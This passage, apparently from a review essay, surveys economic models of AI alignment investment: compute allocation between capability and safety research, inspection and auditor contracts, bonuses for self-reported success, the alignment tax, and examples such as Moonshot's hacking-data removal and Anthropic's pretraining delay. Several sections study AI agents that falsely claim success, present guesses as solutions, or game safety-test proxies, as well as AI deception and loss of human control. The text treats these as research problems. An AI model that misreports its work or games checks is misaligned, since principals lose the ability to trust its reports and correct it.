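| Value with tests only | 18.5 | 24.2 | 25 |
| Value with tests and clarity review | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25 |
| Gain from the review | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

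The review is worth eight times as much when the AI mostly follows the score as when it gives equal weight to the score and the goal. Training that lowered λ from 0.9 to 0.5 would add 5.7 without the review but only about 0.1 with it.

Capability and alignment are complements because they remove different obstacles. Measurement and internalisation, however, both correct the same neglect of clarity, so once one has worked, the other has little left to correct. Wang and Huang's advice to develop measurement and internalisation together can still be right, because a firm that chose each separately could easily pay twice for the same improvement. And because λ is hard to observe, some measurement is useful in case training worked less well than it seemed to.

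### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to solving the investment choice directly. It models a leading AI laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Because the model includes serving customers, which the illustration does not, resources for alignment can come out of present use as well as future performance.

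Capability, F, runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Let K be the laboratory's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x the share that goes to capability research. In the baseline, the speed of progress is:

φ(F) × √(xK)

The factor φ(F) rises tenfold along the way because better models do research faster. The speed of capability research scales with the square root of its share, so halving that share cuts the speed by only 29%. Because computing power keeps growing, halving the share delays the end of an 18-month period by only about four months.

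Let q be the share that goes to safety research. Safety knowledge, Z, grows each month in proportion to:

½ + ½√(q/0.05)

Half of the learning at the usual 5% share therefore needs no dedicated computing power, since a laboratory also learns from studying the models it has deployed. Doubling q to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its monthly probability is:

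(risk of staying at this level of capability + risk of each step × speed) × e^(−Z)

A regulator divides computing power between capability research, safety and customers to minimise the total danger. The regulator may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of computing power, safety 5% and customers 45%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

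Suppose the regulator has already raised safety's share to about 15% by taking computing power from customers. Taking the next unit from capability research would reduce danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it would also delay the point when capability research finishes and frees its computing power. If customers can use all of that power, taking a unit from them removes 0.084 of danger per unit of lost service, while taking it from research removes 0.062, so the unit should come from customers. If they can use none of it, the delay matters less and the figure for research rises to 0.111, so the unit should come from research. Customers are the better source if their share after capability research finishes is above 63.5%, and research is the better source if it is below.

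The result also changes if capability research initially uses more than about 64% of computing power. Gan notes that, according to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the cheaper source.

The numbers depend on untested judgements. The 75% starting risk of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that risk to 40%. But the comparison between the two sources of funding does not depend on how likely catastrophe is, and the result is the same if the starting risk is 25%.

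Gan's other main result, on timing, seems to contradict the investment rule. In the illustration, investing in alignment becomes more worthwhile relative to capability as the AI improves, which suggests leaving most alignment investment until later. But Gan finds that when customers pay for safety research, the amount of computing power given to safety, relative to the amount given to customers, should be highest early on. In the baseline, starting early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case.

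The results differ because the models treat time differently. In the illustration, a firm can lower s at any time and get the full benefit at once. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates slowly and reduces every later risk, so a month's learning is worth most at the beginning. Gan also notes that some economic growth models, in which safety competes with consumption, shift spending towards safety as society gets richer. Gan's own result is the opposite, partly because the model assumes that the danger ends when capability research ends. A firm can therefore invest in alignment later if it can buy alignment quickly, for example by hiring an extra team of reviewers, but not if alignment depends on research that takes years.

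### Which investment should come first

In the illustration, the order in which a firm buys a given set of improvements doesn't affect the final result. The arguments for investing in performance first or alignment first depend on factors the formula leaves out.

One argument for investing in performance first is that a weak AI does little good or harm, so there is little for alignment to improve, as in the second row of the table. Alignment work can also be better informed if it is done later, which is one reason people leave gaps in contracts on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI designers face the same choice between specifying a fuller reward now and a better-informed one later. A firm that writes a detailed clarity standard before it has seen the AI's code may prohibit the wrong things.

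Capable AI can also do alignment research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that much AI research is software engineering, so an AI that automates it would speed up work on its own successors. It would speed up both alignment and capability research, and the balance would depend on how the laboratory used it. When a laboratory delegates alignment research to an AI, it can judge the work only by a proxy, such as a score on a safety test. A misaligned AI might produce research that scores well without making AI safer. Capability therefore helps alignment research most when the AI doing it is already fairly well aligned, so the prospect of using AI for alignment research supports early spending on alignment as much as on performance.

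The main argument for investing in alignment first is that some harm is irreversible. The investment rule assumes that a firm can bear harm this year and reduce it the next. Suppose instead that an AI yields benefits worth W a year but carries a 2% annual risk of a permanent disaster, which would end those benefits and other things worth Y a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the expected present value of both is roughly (W + Y)/0.05. Halving the risk to 1% raises this to (W + Y)/0.04, a gain of 25%. Doubling W instead would gain more than 25% if Y is less than three times W, and less if Y is greater.

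The choice therefore depends on how much an AI could destroy, not only on whether the damage is irreversible. If it could permanently ruin only the project it works on, investing in capability could still be better. Reducing the risk comes first when the AI could destroy things worth much more than its own output, as in a loss of human control.

A second argument applies when the principal cannot retune incentives. If β starts at its best value, the investment rule for a small improvement is the same whether or not the firm then adjusts β. For a large improvement, adjusting β matters considerably. With β unchanged at k = 10 and s = 0.1, doubling capability lowers welfare from 1.80 to 0.72, while halving misalignment raises it to 2.62. Alignment is therefore the safer investment for a firm that rents its AI and cannot change how the supplier trained it, although a cap on activity would recover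 much of what the firm loses.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, omitting one attribute from the proxy can be enough to cause an unlimited loss, so a slightly better proxy may not help at all. A firm in that position gains more from being able to keep correcting the proxy than from improving it once in advance.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the likelihood and severity of misalignment risks grow with capability, as does an AI's ability to deceive people. In the illustration, s and m therefore rise with k, and the firm's estimates of them become less reliable when it needs them most. The mixed results from the gpt-oss and Qwen models count against the claim that s always rises with k. The claim about severity is more secure, because a more capable AI can do more damage with the same misaligned goal.

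Putting alignment first has its own difficulties. Work on today's models may not carry over to later ones, and Gan's baseline assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as capability grows. Slowing down also adds some danger in Gan's model, because the laboratory spends longer at each level of capability and part of the risk builds up over that time. How much competition changes the decision is also uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but they can raise or lower its risk depending on market size.

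Finally, a firm may respond to better alignment by using its AI more. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* discusses whether breakthroughs that make alignment easier would always lead to safer systems. In the illustration, better alignment can increase harm. At k = 10, halving s from 0.1 to 0.05 raises welfare from 1.80 to 3.17, but the firm also raises β, the AI does 71% more, and the off-target harm grows from 1.44 to 2.11. The change benefits a firm that bears the harm itself, as the model assumes, but not anyone else who has to bear it.

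## What spending on alignment buys and what it costs

A firm that spends on alignment pays for an inspection of finished work, a second AI that audits the first, proof that a reported success is real, or extra effort from the company that trains the model. The investment rule assumes that the firm can simply buy a lower s, but these purchases change different parts of the contract and stop being worth their price at different points.

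### Inspecting only some of the work

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out when a customer should pay for a full inspection if the supplier might quietly substitute a weaker model. In the paper's setup, the supplier first chooses which model to run. The customer then sees a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer or the results of a few tests. For each possible signal, the contract specifies in advance whether the customer will pay for a full inspection, and what the supplier earns with and without one. No payment can be negative.

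In this invented example, a strong model costs the supplier $1 more per task than a weak one. The strong model's code passes a quick test 90% of the time, and the weak model's 50%. A full inspection costs the customer d. The strong model's code passes it 80% of the time and the weak model's 20%, whatever the quick test showed. To get the strong model, the customer must offer a bonus large enough that the better chance of earning it is worth $1 to the supplier.

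| Contract | Smallest sufficient bonus | Customer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for passing the quick test | $2.50 | $2.25 |
| Inspect everything, pay for approval | $1.67 | $1.33 + d |
| Inspect only code that passes, pay for approval | $1.61 | $1.16 + 0.9d |

Inspecting only the code that passes is always cheaper than inspecting everything. It is also cheaper than relying on the quick test alone, as long as an inspection costs less than about $1.21. Above that price, the customer should rely on the quick test, even though it is noisy.

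If the customer would have insisted on the strong model anyway, inspection doesn't improve the software. It only reduces the supplier's profit and uses up the inspector's time. But suppose the strong model's work is worth just $2 more than the weak model's. Without inspection, the customer would have to pay $2.25 for the strong model and so would settle for the weak one. With inspections at 50 cents each, the strong model costs $1.61, so the customer switches to it, and inspection creates value as well as moving money.

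The cost of inspection can also use up the entire gain. The same five researchers made this point in 2025, calling such agreements contracts with a second opinion. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues give an example in *Clause for Concern* where good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2, the cheap signal reveals nothing, and an inspection that reveals everything costs 1. The first-best is 1, but the principal has nothing left after paying both the agent and the inspector. This cannot happen in the standard model without inspection, where the principal can always keep some fraction of the first-best by paying the agent a simple share of the proceeds.

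### Finding the best inspection policy

Once the customer has decided which signals to inspect, finding the cheapest payments is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Choosing the signals is harder, because 20 possible signals allow more than a million inspection policies.

Finding the best contract is NP-hard in general, and so is getting within any fixed factor of it, which means that no known algorithm can do either quickly in every case. Saig and colleagues prove that two common situations are easier. If the supplier has only a few models to choose from, at least one best contract involves inspecting no more signals than there are models, so an algorithm can ignore all the larger combinations. The general difficulty is therefore not a concern for a firm choosing among four or five models. If instead the inspection is independent of the cheap signal and the customer wants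 the most expensive model, the best contract pays for at most one signal and one inspection result, so the algorithm can try the signals one at a time.

Their question-answering experiment used three OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether an answer ran to more than 250 characters, and the cost of an inspection was the cost of having a person compare the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. Length was informative because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three models, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The customer's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, but that figure depends on the researchers' assumption that a winning answer is worth $2.

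The coding experiment used the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 reported software bugs. The customer ran two tests and could then pay to inspect the code with a suite of eight. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to inspect code that had passed both of the first two. At a higher price, it was to inspect code that had failed both, which calls for fewer inspections because a strong model seldom fails both. When tests were more expensive still, the best policy was to inspect nothing. When the researchers also varied the number of tests, the best combination was 3 at first and 17 in the full suite. No supplier took part in either experiment. The researchers calculated the contracts from recorded results, assuming that a supplier maximises its profit.

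Random checks seem to make inspection almost free. In the invented example, the customer could inspect one in every hundred programs that pass the quick test and raise the bonus for approval from $1.61 to $161. The supplier's average income and incentive would stay the same, while inspection costs would fall by 99%. Inspecting one in a thousand, with a bonus of $1,613, would cost even less. There is no best contract, because the customer could always save more by inspecting less often and offering an even more absurd bonus.

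Saig and colleagues show that the problem disappears under either of two realistic limits. The customer may be unable to commit to an inspection rate, and so must be willing to inspect when the time comes. Or an inspection may only be able to reduce the payment, as when it looks for security flaws. Under either limit, random inspection never costs more than a fixed rule and sometimes costs less. A developer training an AI can give reward for free, but still has reason to avoid rare, huge rewards, which would make the score very noisy and slow the training down.

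### Auditors and penalties

Inspection contracts act on the supplier, whereas Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, build the checking into training. One AI, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to challenge. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. The solver's offence might be presenting a confident guess as a solution.

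The solver gains something from misbehaving, which we can call the temptation. If the auditor catches it, it loses the gap between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one. It therefore behaves well when the chance of an audit multiplied by this gap exceeds the temptation. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, but pays a cost for every audit and a charge for every false alarm, so it audits only if it expects to find enough bad answers. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its behaviour:

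share of answers audited = temptation / penalty gap

share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm charge)

The penalty doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose the temptation is 1, the penalty gap is 2, the catch reward is 4, and the audit cost and false-alarm charge are both 1. Then the auditor checks half of the answers, and 60% of all answers are good. If the developer raises the penalty so that the gap is 5, the auditor checks only 20% of the answers, and the share of good answers stays at 60%. Unaudited bad answers rise from 20% to 32% of all answers.

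This happens because a heavier penalty at first makes the solver behave better. The auditor then finds little to catch and audits less, until the solver gains from misbehaving again. The developer saves money on audits but gets no more alignment. To get more alignment, it has to improve the auditor's incentives. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch to 8 raises the share of good answers to 78%, and halving the audit cost raises it to 70%.

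The result depends on an auditor that responds to rewards. If the developer fixes the audit rate at 30% by rule, any penalty gap above 3.3 deters the solver completely, as Becker's theory suggests. The developer must then keep paying for audits that find almost nothing, despite the temptation to cut them.

Agarwal and colleagues add that training two AIs against each other may not settle at the equilibrium, so they let the rewards change during training. In their experiment, the solver and auditor both started as the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. The solver wrote a program or declined to. The auditor then wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or let the program pass. After each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well but sometimes trying others.

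"Worked well" was defined by how much each outcome was worth to the principal. A correct program that the auditor left alone was worth 1, a wrong program that it caught 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1.

Over 80 rounds of training with the adaptive method, the share of the solver's responses to held-out problems that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. The best fixed-reward alternative ended at 60%, and training without an auditor left the share at 62%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive method gave wrong programs on 57% of tasks, against 84% with a simple fixed reward for correctness.

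But the solver also declined much more often on LiveCodeBench. It solved fewer problems in total than under the fixed reward, and it did worse than the original model on the researchers' own scale of values. The scale may be partly responsible, because it gives a wrong program that the auditor catches five times the value of an honest refusal. The researchers suggest recalibrating the scale when the problems change. They also tried training a solver without an auditor and rewarding it for declining, and it learned to decline nearly everything.

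All the methods used the same number of training steps, but those with an auditor needed extra compute to generate tests and run the programs. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. Auditing is also unusually easy in programming, because running the code shows who was right.

### Bonuses for claimed success

The easiest way to find out whether an AI has done its job is to ask it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* models a principal who gives the AI a base allowance, and a bonus whenever it reports success. If nobody checks the report, the AI gets the bonus whether or not it succeeded. Any positive bonus then makes claiming success the best policy, but gives the AI no reason to work harder, because the bonus doesn't depend on the work.

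In a simulation of 3,000 tasks, paying an unverified bonus of half of each task's value wasted the money. The simulated agent succeeded at 54.4% of tasks without the bonus and 54.7% with it, which is no real difference, but the principal's net value after bonuses fell from 5,269 to −3,166. A third of the agent's claims were false in both cases because the simulation sets the rate of false claims without reference to the bonus. The simulation therefore can't show whether bonuses make an agent lie more.

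Checking every task raised success to 63% and cut false claims to 15%, but it lowered the value produced per unit of resources from 7.09 to 5.06. A fuller system, which decided task by task how much to check and which model to use, reached 81% success and a value of 16.67 per unit of resources. Most of this improvement came from choosing the right model and permissions. Removing verification from the full system raised the return on resources by 14%, because checks use a lot of resources, but lowered net value by 9%, because the principal then paid for more false claims.

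When bonuses are real money, a principal should count them before deciding that checks are too expensive. In training, rewards cost no money, but each reward for a false claim makes the AI more likely to produce another.

Several weak checks can together catch as many false claims as one strong check if they fail independently. If each of two checks catches 70% of false claims, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% get past both. When real successes are rare, 9% is too optimistic as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, though the paper treats it as one. Suppose an AI succeeds at 10 tasks out of 100, claims success at all of them, and loses only the bonus when caught. About 8 of its 90 false claims get past both checks, so about 45% of the successes the principal pays for are false. Checks also tend to fail together, for example when a tester and a reviewer rely on the same mistaken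 specification.

Real models behaved better than the simulated agent. In 240 runs on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and looking up facts in documents, false claims made up at most 1.7% of results in any condition. Telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success had no detectable effect on how often it succeeded. But the runs were short, and an outside program checked the answers. An AI that works for weeks and writes its own progress reports has more opportunity to exaggerate.

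### Paying the developer to align the AI

A customer can also pay an AI's developer to align it better. Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, treat the user as the principal and the developer as the agent. The developer chooses between low alignment and high alignment, which takes more work but gives the user a larger benefit on average. Luck also affects the benefit, so the user can't tell from the result which level the developer chose.

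If the user can observe the level of alignment, they can specify it in the contract and pay a fixed fee. When the developer is risk-averse, a fixed fee is the only optimal arrangement, because any other would expose the developer to unnecessary risk. If the user can't observe the level, a fixed fee gets only low alignment, because the developer is paid the same for less work. To get high alignment, the user then has to make pay depend on the benefit, π.

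For a developer that is indifferent to risk, Yoo and Giannetti prove that one simple contract achieves the first-best:

w = π − α

The developer receives the entire benefit and pays the user a fixed amount, α, called the alignment price. Suppose high alignment costs the developer $30,000 and produces an average benefit of $100,000, while low alignment costs $10,000 and produces $60,000. Welfare, the average benefit minus the cost, is $70,000 with high alignment and $50,000 with low. If α is $70,000, the developer chooses high alignment because it breaks even on average, whereas with low alignment it would lose $20,000. The user gets $70,000 whatever happens, the same amount it would get if it could observe the developer's work.

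This result depends on the developer being risk neutral. In a bad year the benefit may be only $20,000, and the developer still owes $70,000. If the developer minds such losses, the usual trade-off between risk and incentives returns, and the best contract will normally leave the user with some of the risk and the developer with a weaker incentive. A small company may be unable to pay at all. Saig and colleagues' rule that payments can't be negative would prohibit the contract.

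The contract also requires both sides to measure π, the real benefit of a well-aligned AI. The coding firm uses tests because it can't measure π. If it paid the developer according to the test score, the developer would have an incentive to align the AI with the tests. Yoo and Giannetti's contract therefore solves the problem of hidden effort but not the problem of the proxy. It suits work whose value soon appears in the accounts, such as collecting debts or cutting an electricity bill, better than work whose faults take years to emerge.

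### What safety training costs in performance

Training an AI to behave more safely can make it worse at other things. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when developers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading pictures. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021. Lin and colleagues later found that training language models on human feedback made them worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

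The usual measure of how much general performance a model loses in safety training is the one *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses. It takes the model's score on a set of general tests before the training and subtracts its score afterwards. The result can be negative, which means the training made the model more useful.

Recent research has concentrated on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that teaching a model to reason this way made it less safe. Safety training readily restored the lost safety but reduced accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on examples of direct refusals made the model safer than training on SafeChain, an alternative set of examples, but reduced accuracy more. *Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

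The survey goes further and defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* disagrees, noting that the studies behind the idea measure different things under particular training methods. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The evidence better supports this view, because much of the loss seems to come from crude methods. One technique freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training updates the rest. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* adjusts each training update so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't worsen the model's general performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses verifiable rewards, with the aim of improving safety without weakening reasoning.

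*Alignment Pretraining* counts both lost accuracy and difficulty of implementation as part of a method's tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods that lose little accuracy and are easy to implement. Its own approach adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data and needs no new algorithm.

A firm cannot use any of these measurements directly in the investment rule. It needs to compare the break-even sacrifice with how much more computing it will need to get the same work done, and a three-point fall on a mathematics benchmark is little help in estimating that. A benchmark for refusing harmful requests also does not measure s for a coding firm, which is worried about unclear code.

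The alignment tax can be positive or negative, depending on how performance is measured. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the adaptive rewards raised the share of attempted problems that the solver got right, both on the held-out problems and on LiveCodeBench. A firm that has to find and repair every wrong program would pay for this training, because it makes the AI more useful as well as better aligned. But the trained AI also solves fewer problems, so a firm that runs every program through a reliable test and discards the failures would pay to avoid the training.

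### Giving up a skill: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Sometimes the purpose of the spending is to reduce performance. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the files containing its learned parameters) anyone can download. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about hacking from both the model's training text and its reinforcement-learning tasks.

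Moonshot also tested a similar version without these measures, so their effect on performance is unusually easy to see. That version scored 90.5% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released model scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot said the released model kept its general coding skills.

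Removing the material during training leaves a supplier less flexibility than blocking dangerous requests later. A supplier that runs its model on its own computers can monitor customers, change its filters and make exceptions for security professionals. Moonshot gives up that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can strip out a filter. It therefore had to apply the restriction to every user. Some of those users will be defenders, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that receives little attention.

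In the terms of the illustrative model, Moonshot lowered m, the damage that misdirected work can do, but not s, because the AI is no more likely to pursue its user's real goal. A user with a harmful goal is a different problem from a misaligned proxy, but the trade-off has the same form, since the company gave up some capability in order to limit harm. The size of the reduction in m is less clear. The model still scored higher than its predecessor, so the measures slowed the growth of a dangerous skill without reversing it.

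### Giving up time: Anthropic's delay

A developer can also delay a model to work on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company he heads, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

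Along with the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company is also revising its reinforcement-learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if the improvements are not good enough in January.

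Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that reasoning, the harm from a delay depends on how close competitors are. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead but matter little to a company two years ahead. The break-even formula includes only the loss of capability, not what rivals do with the time.

Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any measure of readiness. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for investors, which attributed it to protecting against theft and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and cost it revenue. Meanwhile, it released new models on November 9. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning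 the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in an investor filing carries legal risk.

Anthropic's rule also differs from the investment rule. Anthropic will wait until the model's security and alignment meet a standard it has set, whereas under the investment rule it would stop when another week of that work was worth less than another week of progress. A fixed standard makes sense if falling short could cause irreversible harm, but it doesn't limit how long the work takes. Anthropic has spent at least six weeks so far and does not yet know how many it will need in total.

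## When a closer objective gives a worse result

The investment rule counts any fall in s as a gain. This follows from the two-task model, in which the AI already knows how each action affects its score and cares only about its score and its own costs. A real AI has to learn what its actions do, and it brings habits from earlier training. Under those conditions, an AI with exactly the principal's priorities can serve the principal worse than one whose priorities differ.

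### When the reward also affects learning

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to read chest X-rays. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill the patient, while a false alarm is only an inconvenience, so the hospital regards a missed case as 99 times as bad. It is common to align the AI with this preference by making the training penalty 99 times as heavy for pneumonia cases, but *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can give worse results, even by the hospital's own standard.

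They explain this by separating choosing from learning. The penalty affects both which diagnosis the AI chooses, given what it knows about an X-ray, and how much the AI gains by learning to tell X-rays apart.

The AI gives each diagnosis a probability. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. Under this penalty, an AI that thinks the chance of pneumonia is q does best by reporting q. If the hospital multiplies the penalty for pneumonia cases by 99, the AI does best by reporting:

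p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

It then reports 50% when it estimates the chance at 1%, 92% when it estimates 10%, and 99% when it estimates 50%. These reports lead to the right choices, because the hospital wants to treat any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%, and those are the patients for whom the AI reports more than 50%. But once pneumonia is at all likely by the AI's estimate, learning more hardly changes its report.

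In a group of patients who each have a 50% chance of pneumonia, the AI could learn to recognise a feature that splits them into two equal groups with chances of 10% and 90%. Learning this feature would cut the AI's expected loss by 53% with equal penalties, but by only 31% with the 99-to-1 penalty. Making every penalty larger would not help, because engineers would normally compensate by making the AI learn in smaller steps.

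Autor and colleagues tested this with deep neural networks on chest X-rays and with a transformer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled photographs. In each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They compared training the AI on the weighted penalty with training it on equal penalties and then applying the weights to its predictions. The table gives averages over five runs. The loss includes the 99-to-1 weights in both cases, and lower is better.

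| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training every time. For every class except infiltration, the worst of five runs with this method beat the best run of weighted training. The effect on final decisions was smaller, since a slightly better probability often leads to the same diagnosis. On a score that counts each correct answer by its weight, the pneumonia model improved from 0.292 to 0.309, while the models for enlarged hearts and infiltration did not improve.

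The experiments are better evidence that weighted training did worse than of why it did. In a choice between two diagnoses, shifting the weights to 99 to 1 without changing their total reduces the gain from learning only where the chance of disease is above 1%, and increases it below that. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. The weighted model may also have done worse because it relied too heavily on those few images, which carried about 23% of the total weight.

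Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation, that models learn more efficiently with equal weights. They point out that weighted training did better than neutral training when they left the neutral model's predictions unadjusted. But an unadjusted model would do badly on a weighted measure however much it had learned, so this comparison does not rule out the explanation.

Earlier work supports the more general claim that the penalty affects learning. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) question the "folk theory" that an algorithm learns in whatever way best minimises its training loss. When they varied the loss for a network that predicted pneumonia, its learning changed much as a person's might if learning took effort.

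### Applying the priorities afterwards

The hospital can fix this with little extra work. It trains the AI with equal penalties, multiplies each predicted probability by the weight for that diagnosis, rescales the results to add up to one, and picks the diagnosis with the highest score. With two possible diagnoses, a 2% predicted chance of pneumonia becomes a score of 67%, so the hospital treats the patient. If the hospital later decides that a missed case is only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it can change the weight without retraining the AI.

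This result applies to machines directly, but it may not extend to every kind of AI. It depends on imperfect learning, because an AI that could learn everything would need only the final adjustment. The remedy also requires a point between prediction and action where the principal can step in. A coding agent, for example, takes hundreds of steps and doesn't produce a single probability that the firm could reweight. Autor and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in more complex settings, but they studied only classification.

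The finding counts only against using the hospital's priorities as the training penalty, not against alignment. Those priorities still decide the diagnosis, and leaving them out altogether gave worse results than weighted training. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' example of the political question, rewards equal to the user's true values worked less well than exaggerated ones.

### An agent that cares more than the principal does

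A principal can also gain from an agent whose priorities really differ from its own. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study a manager who divides a fixed resource between two aims, one of which the firm can measure much better than the other. They find that the firm should hire a manager who cares more about the poorly measured aim than the firm does, and reward the manager strongly for the better measured one.

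Their model fits the coding firm if the AI spends a share x of its time on correctness and the rest on clarity. Projects differ in how much an extra hour on either aim would add to the software's value and to the AI's score. The AI can see these differences before it starts, but the firm can't. Across projects, an extra hour's effect on the test score has a correlation of ρ₁ = 0.9 with its effect on real correctness. For clarity, which reviewers score unreliably, the correlation is only ρ₂ = 0.1.

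The firm's usual preference is an even split, and it loses ½(x − ½)² when the AI departs from that. The AI has its own preferred share, t, and bears a cost of ½(x − t)² for departing from it. The firm rewards the test score at strength b₁ and the clarity score at strength b₂. If p₁ and p₂ are the effects of extra time on the two scores, the AI chooses:

x = t + b₁p₁ − b₂p₂

Suppose that all the effects on score and value have an average and a standard deviation of 1. The AI then spends t + b₁ − b₂ of its time on correctness on average. The value of the work minus both sides' costs is:

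1 + ρ₁b₁ + ρ₂b₂ − ½(t − ½ + b₁ − b₂)² − ½(b₁ − b₂)² − b₁² − b₂²

The terms ρ₁b₁ and ρ₂b₂ are the benefit of having the AI respond to what it knows about each project. Rewarding tests brings a large benefit, because the AI puts more time into correctness where correctness is worth more. The benefit from rewarding clarity scores is small, because the AI mostly puts time into clarity where the reviewers are easy to impress. The firm should therefore make b₁ larger than b₂, as in Baker's work on distorted measures. But this also shifts the AI's time away from clarity on the average project.

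The firm could correct this by weakening the reward for tests, but the AI would then respond less to what it knows about correctness. Or it could strengthen the reward for clarity scores, but the AI would then chase an unreliable measure. The third option is to use an AI that already leans towards clarity. The AI's preference, t, appears in only one term, which disappears when t = ½ − (b₁ − b₂). Choosing the best rewards as well gives:

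t = ½ − (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/4 = 0.3

The table shows what the firm gets from four AIs with different preferences if it chooses the best rewards for each.

| AI's preferred share for correctness | Reward for tests (b₁) | Reward for clarity (b₂) | Average share spent on correctness | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 77% | 1.112 |
| 0.5 (same as the firm) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 63% | 1.152 |
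| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50% | 1.165 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 37% | 1.152 |

The AI that shares the firm's preference spends too much time on correctness. The AI that prefers 0.3 divides its time evenly on average, as the firm wants, even though it receives a stronger reward for tests. The rewards make its behaviour better aligned than the first AI's, although its preferences are misaligned.

The gain from biasing the AI is modest. Without rewards, an AI that shared the firm's preference would produce 1. Rewards add 0.152 with that AI and 0.165, or 9% more, with an ideally biased one. An AI with twice the ideal bias is no better than an unbiased one. A bias of the ideal size in the wrong direction loses three times as much as the right bias gains, so the firm must know which of its measures is worse.

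### Whether to build such a bias into an AI

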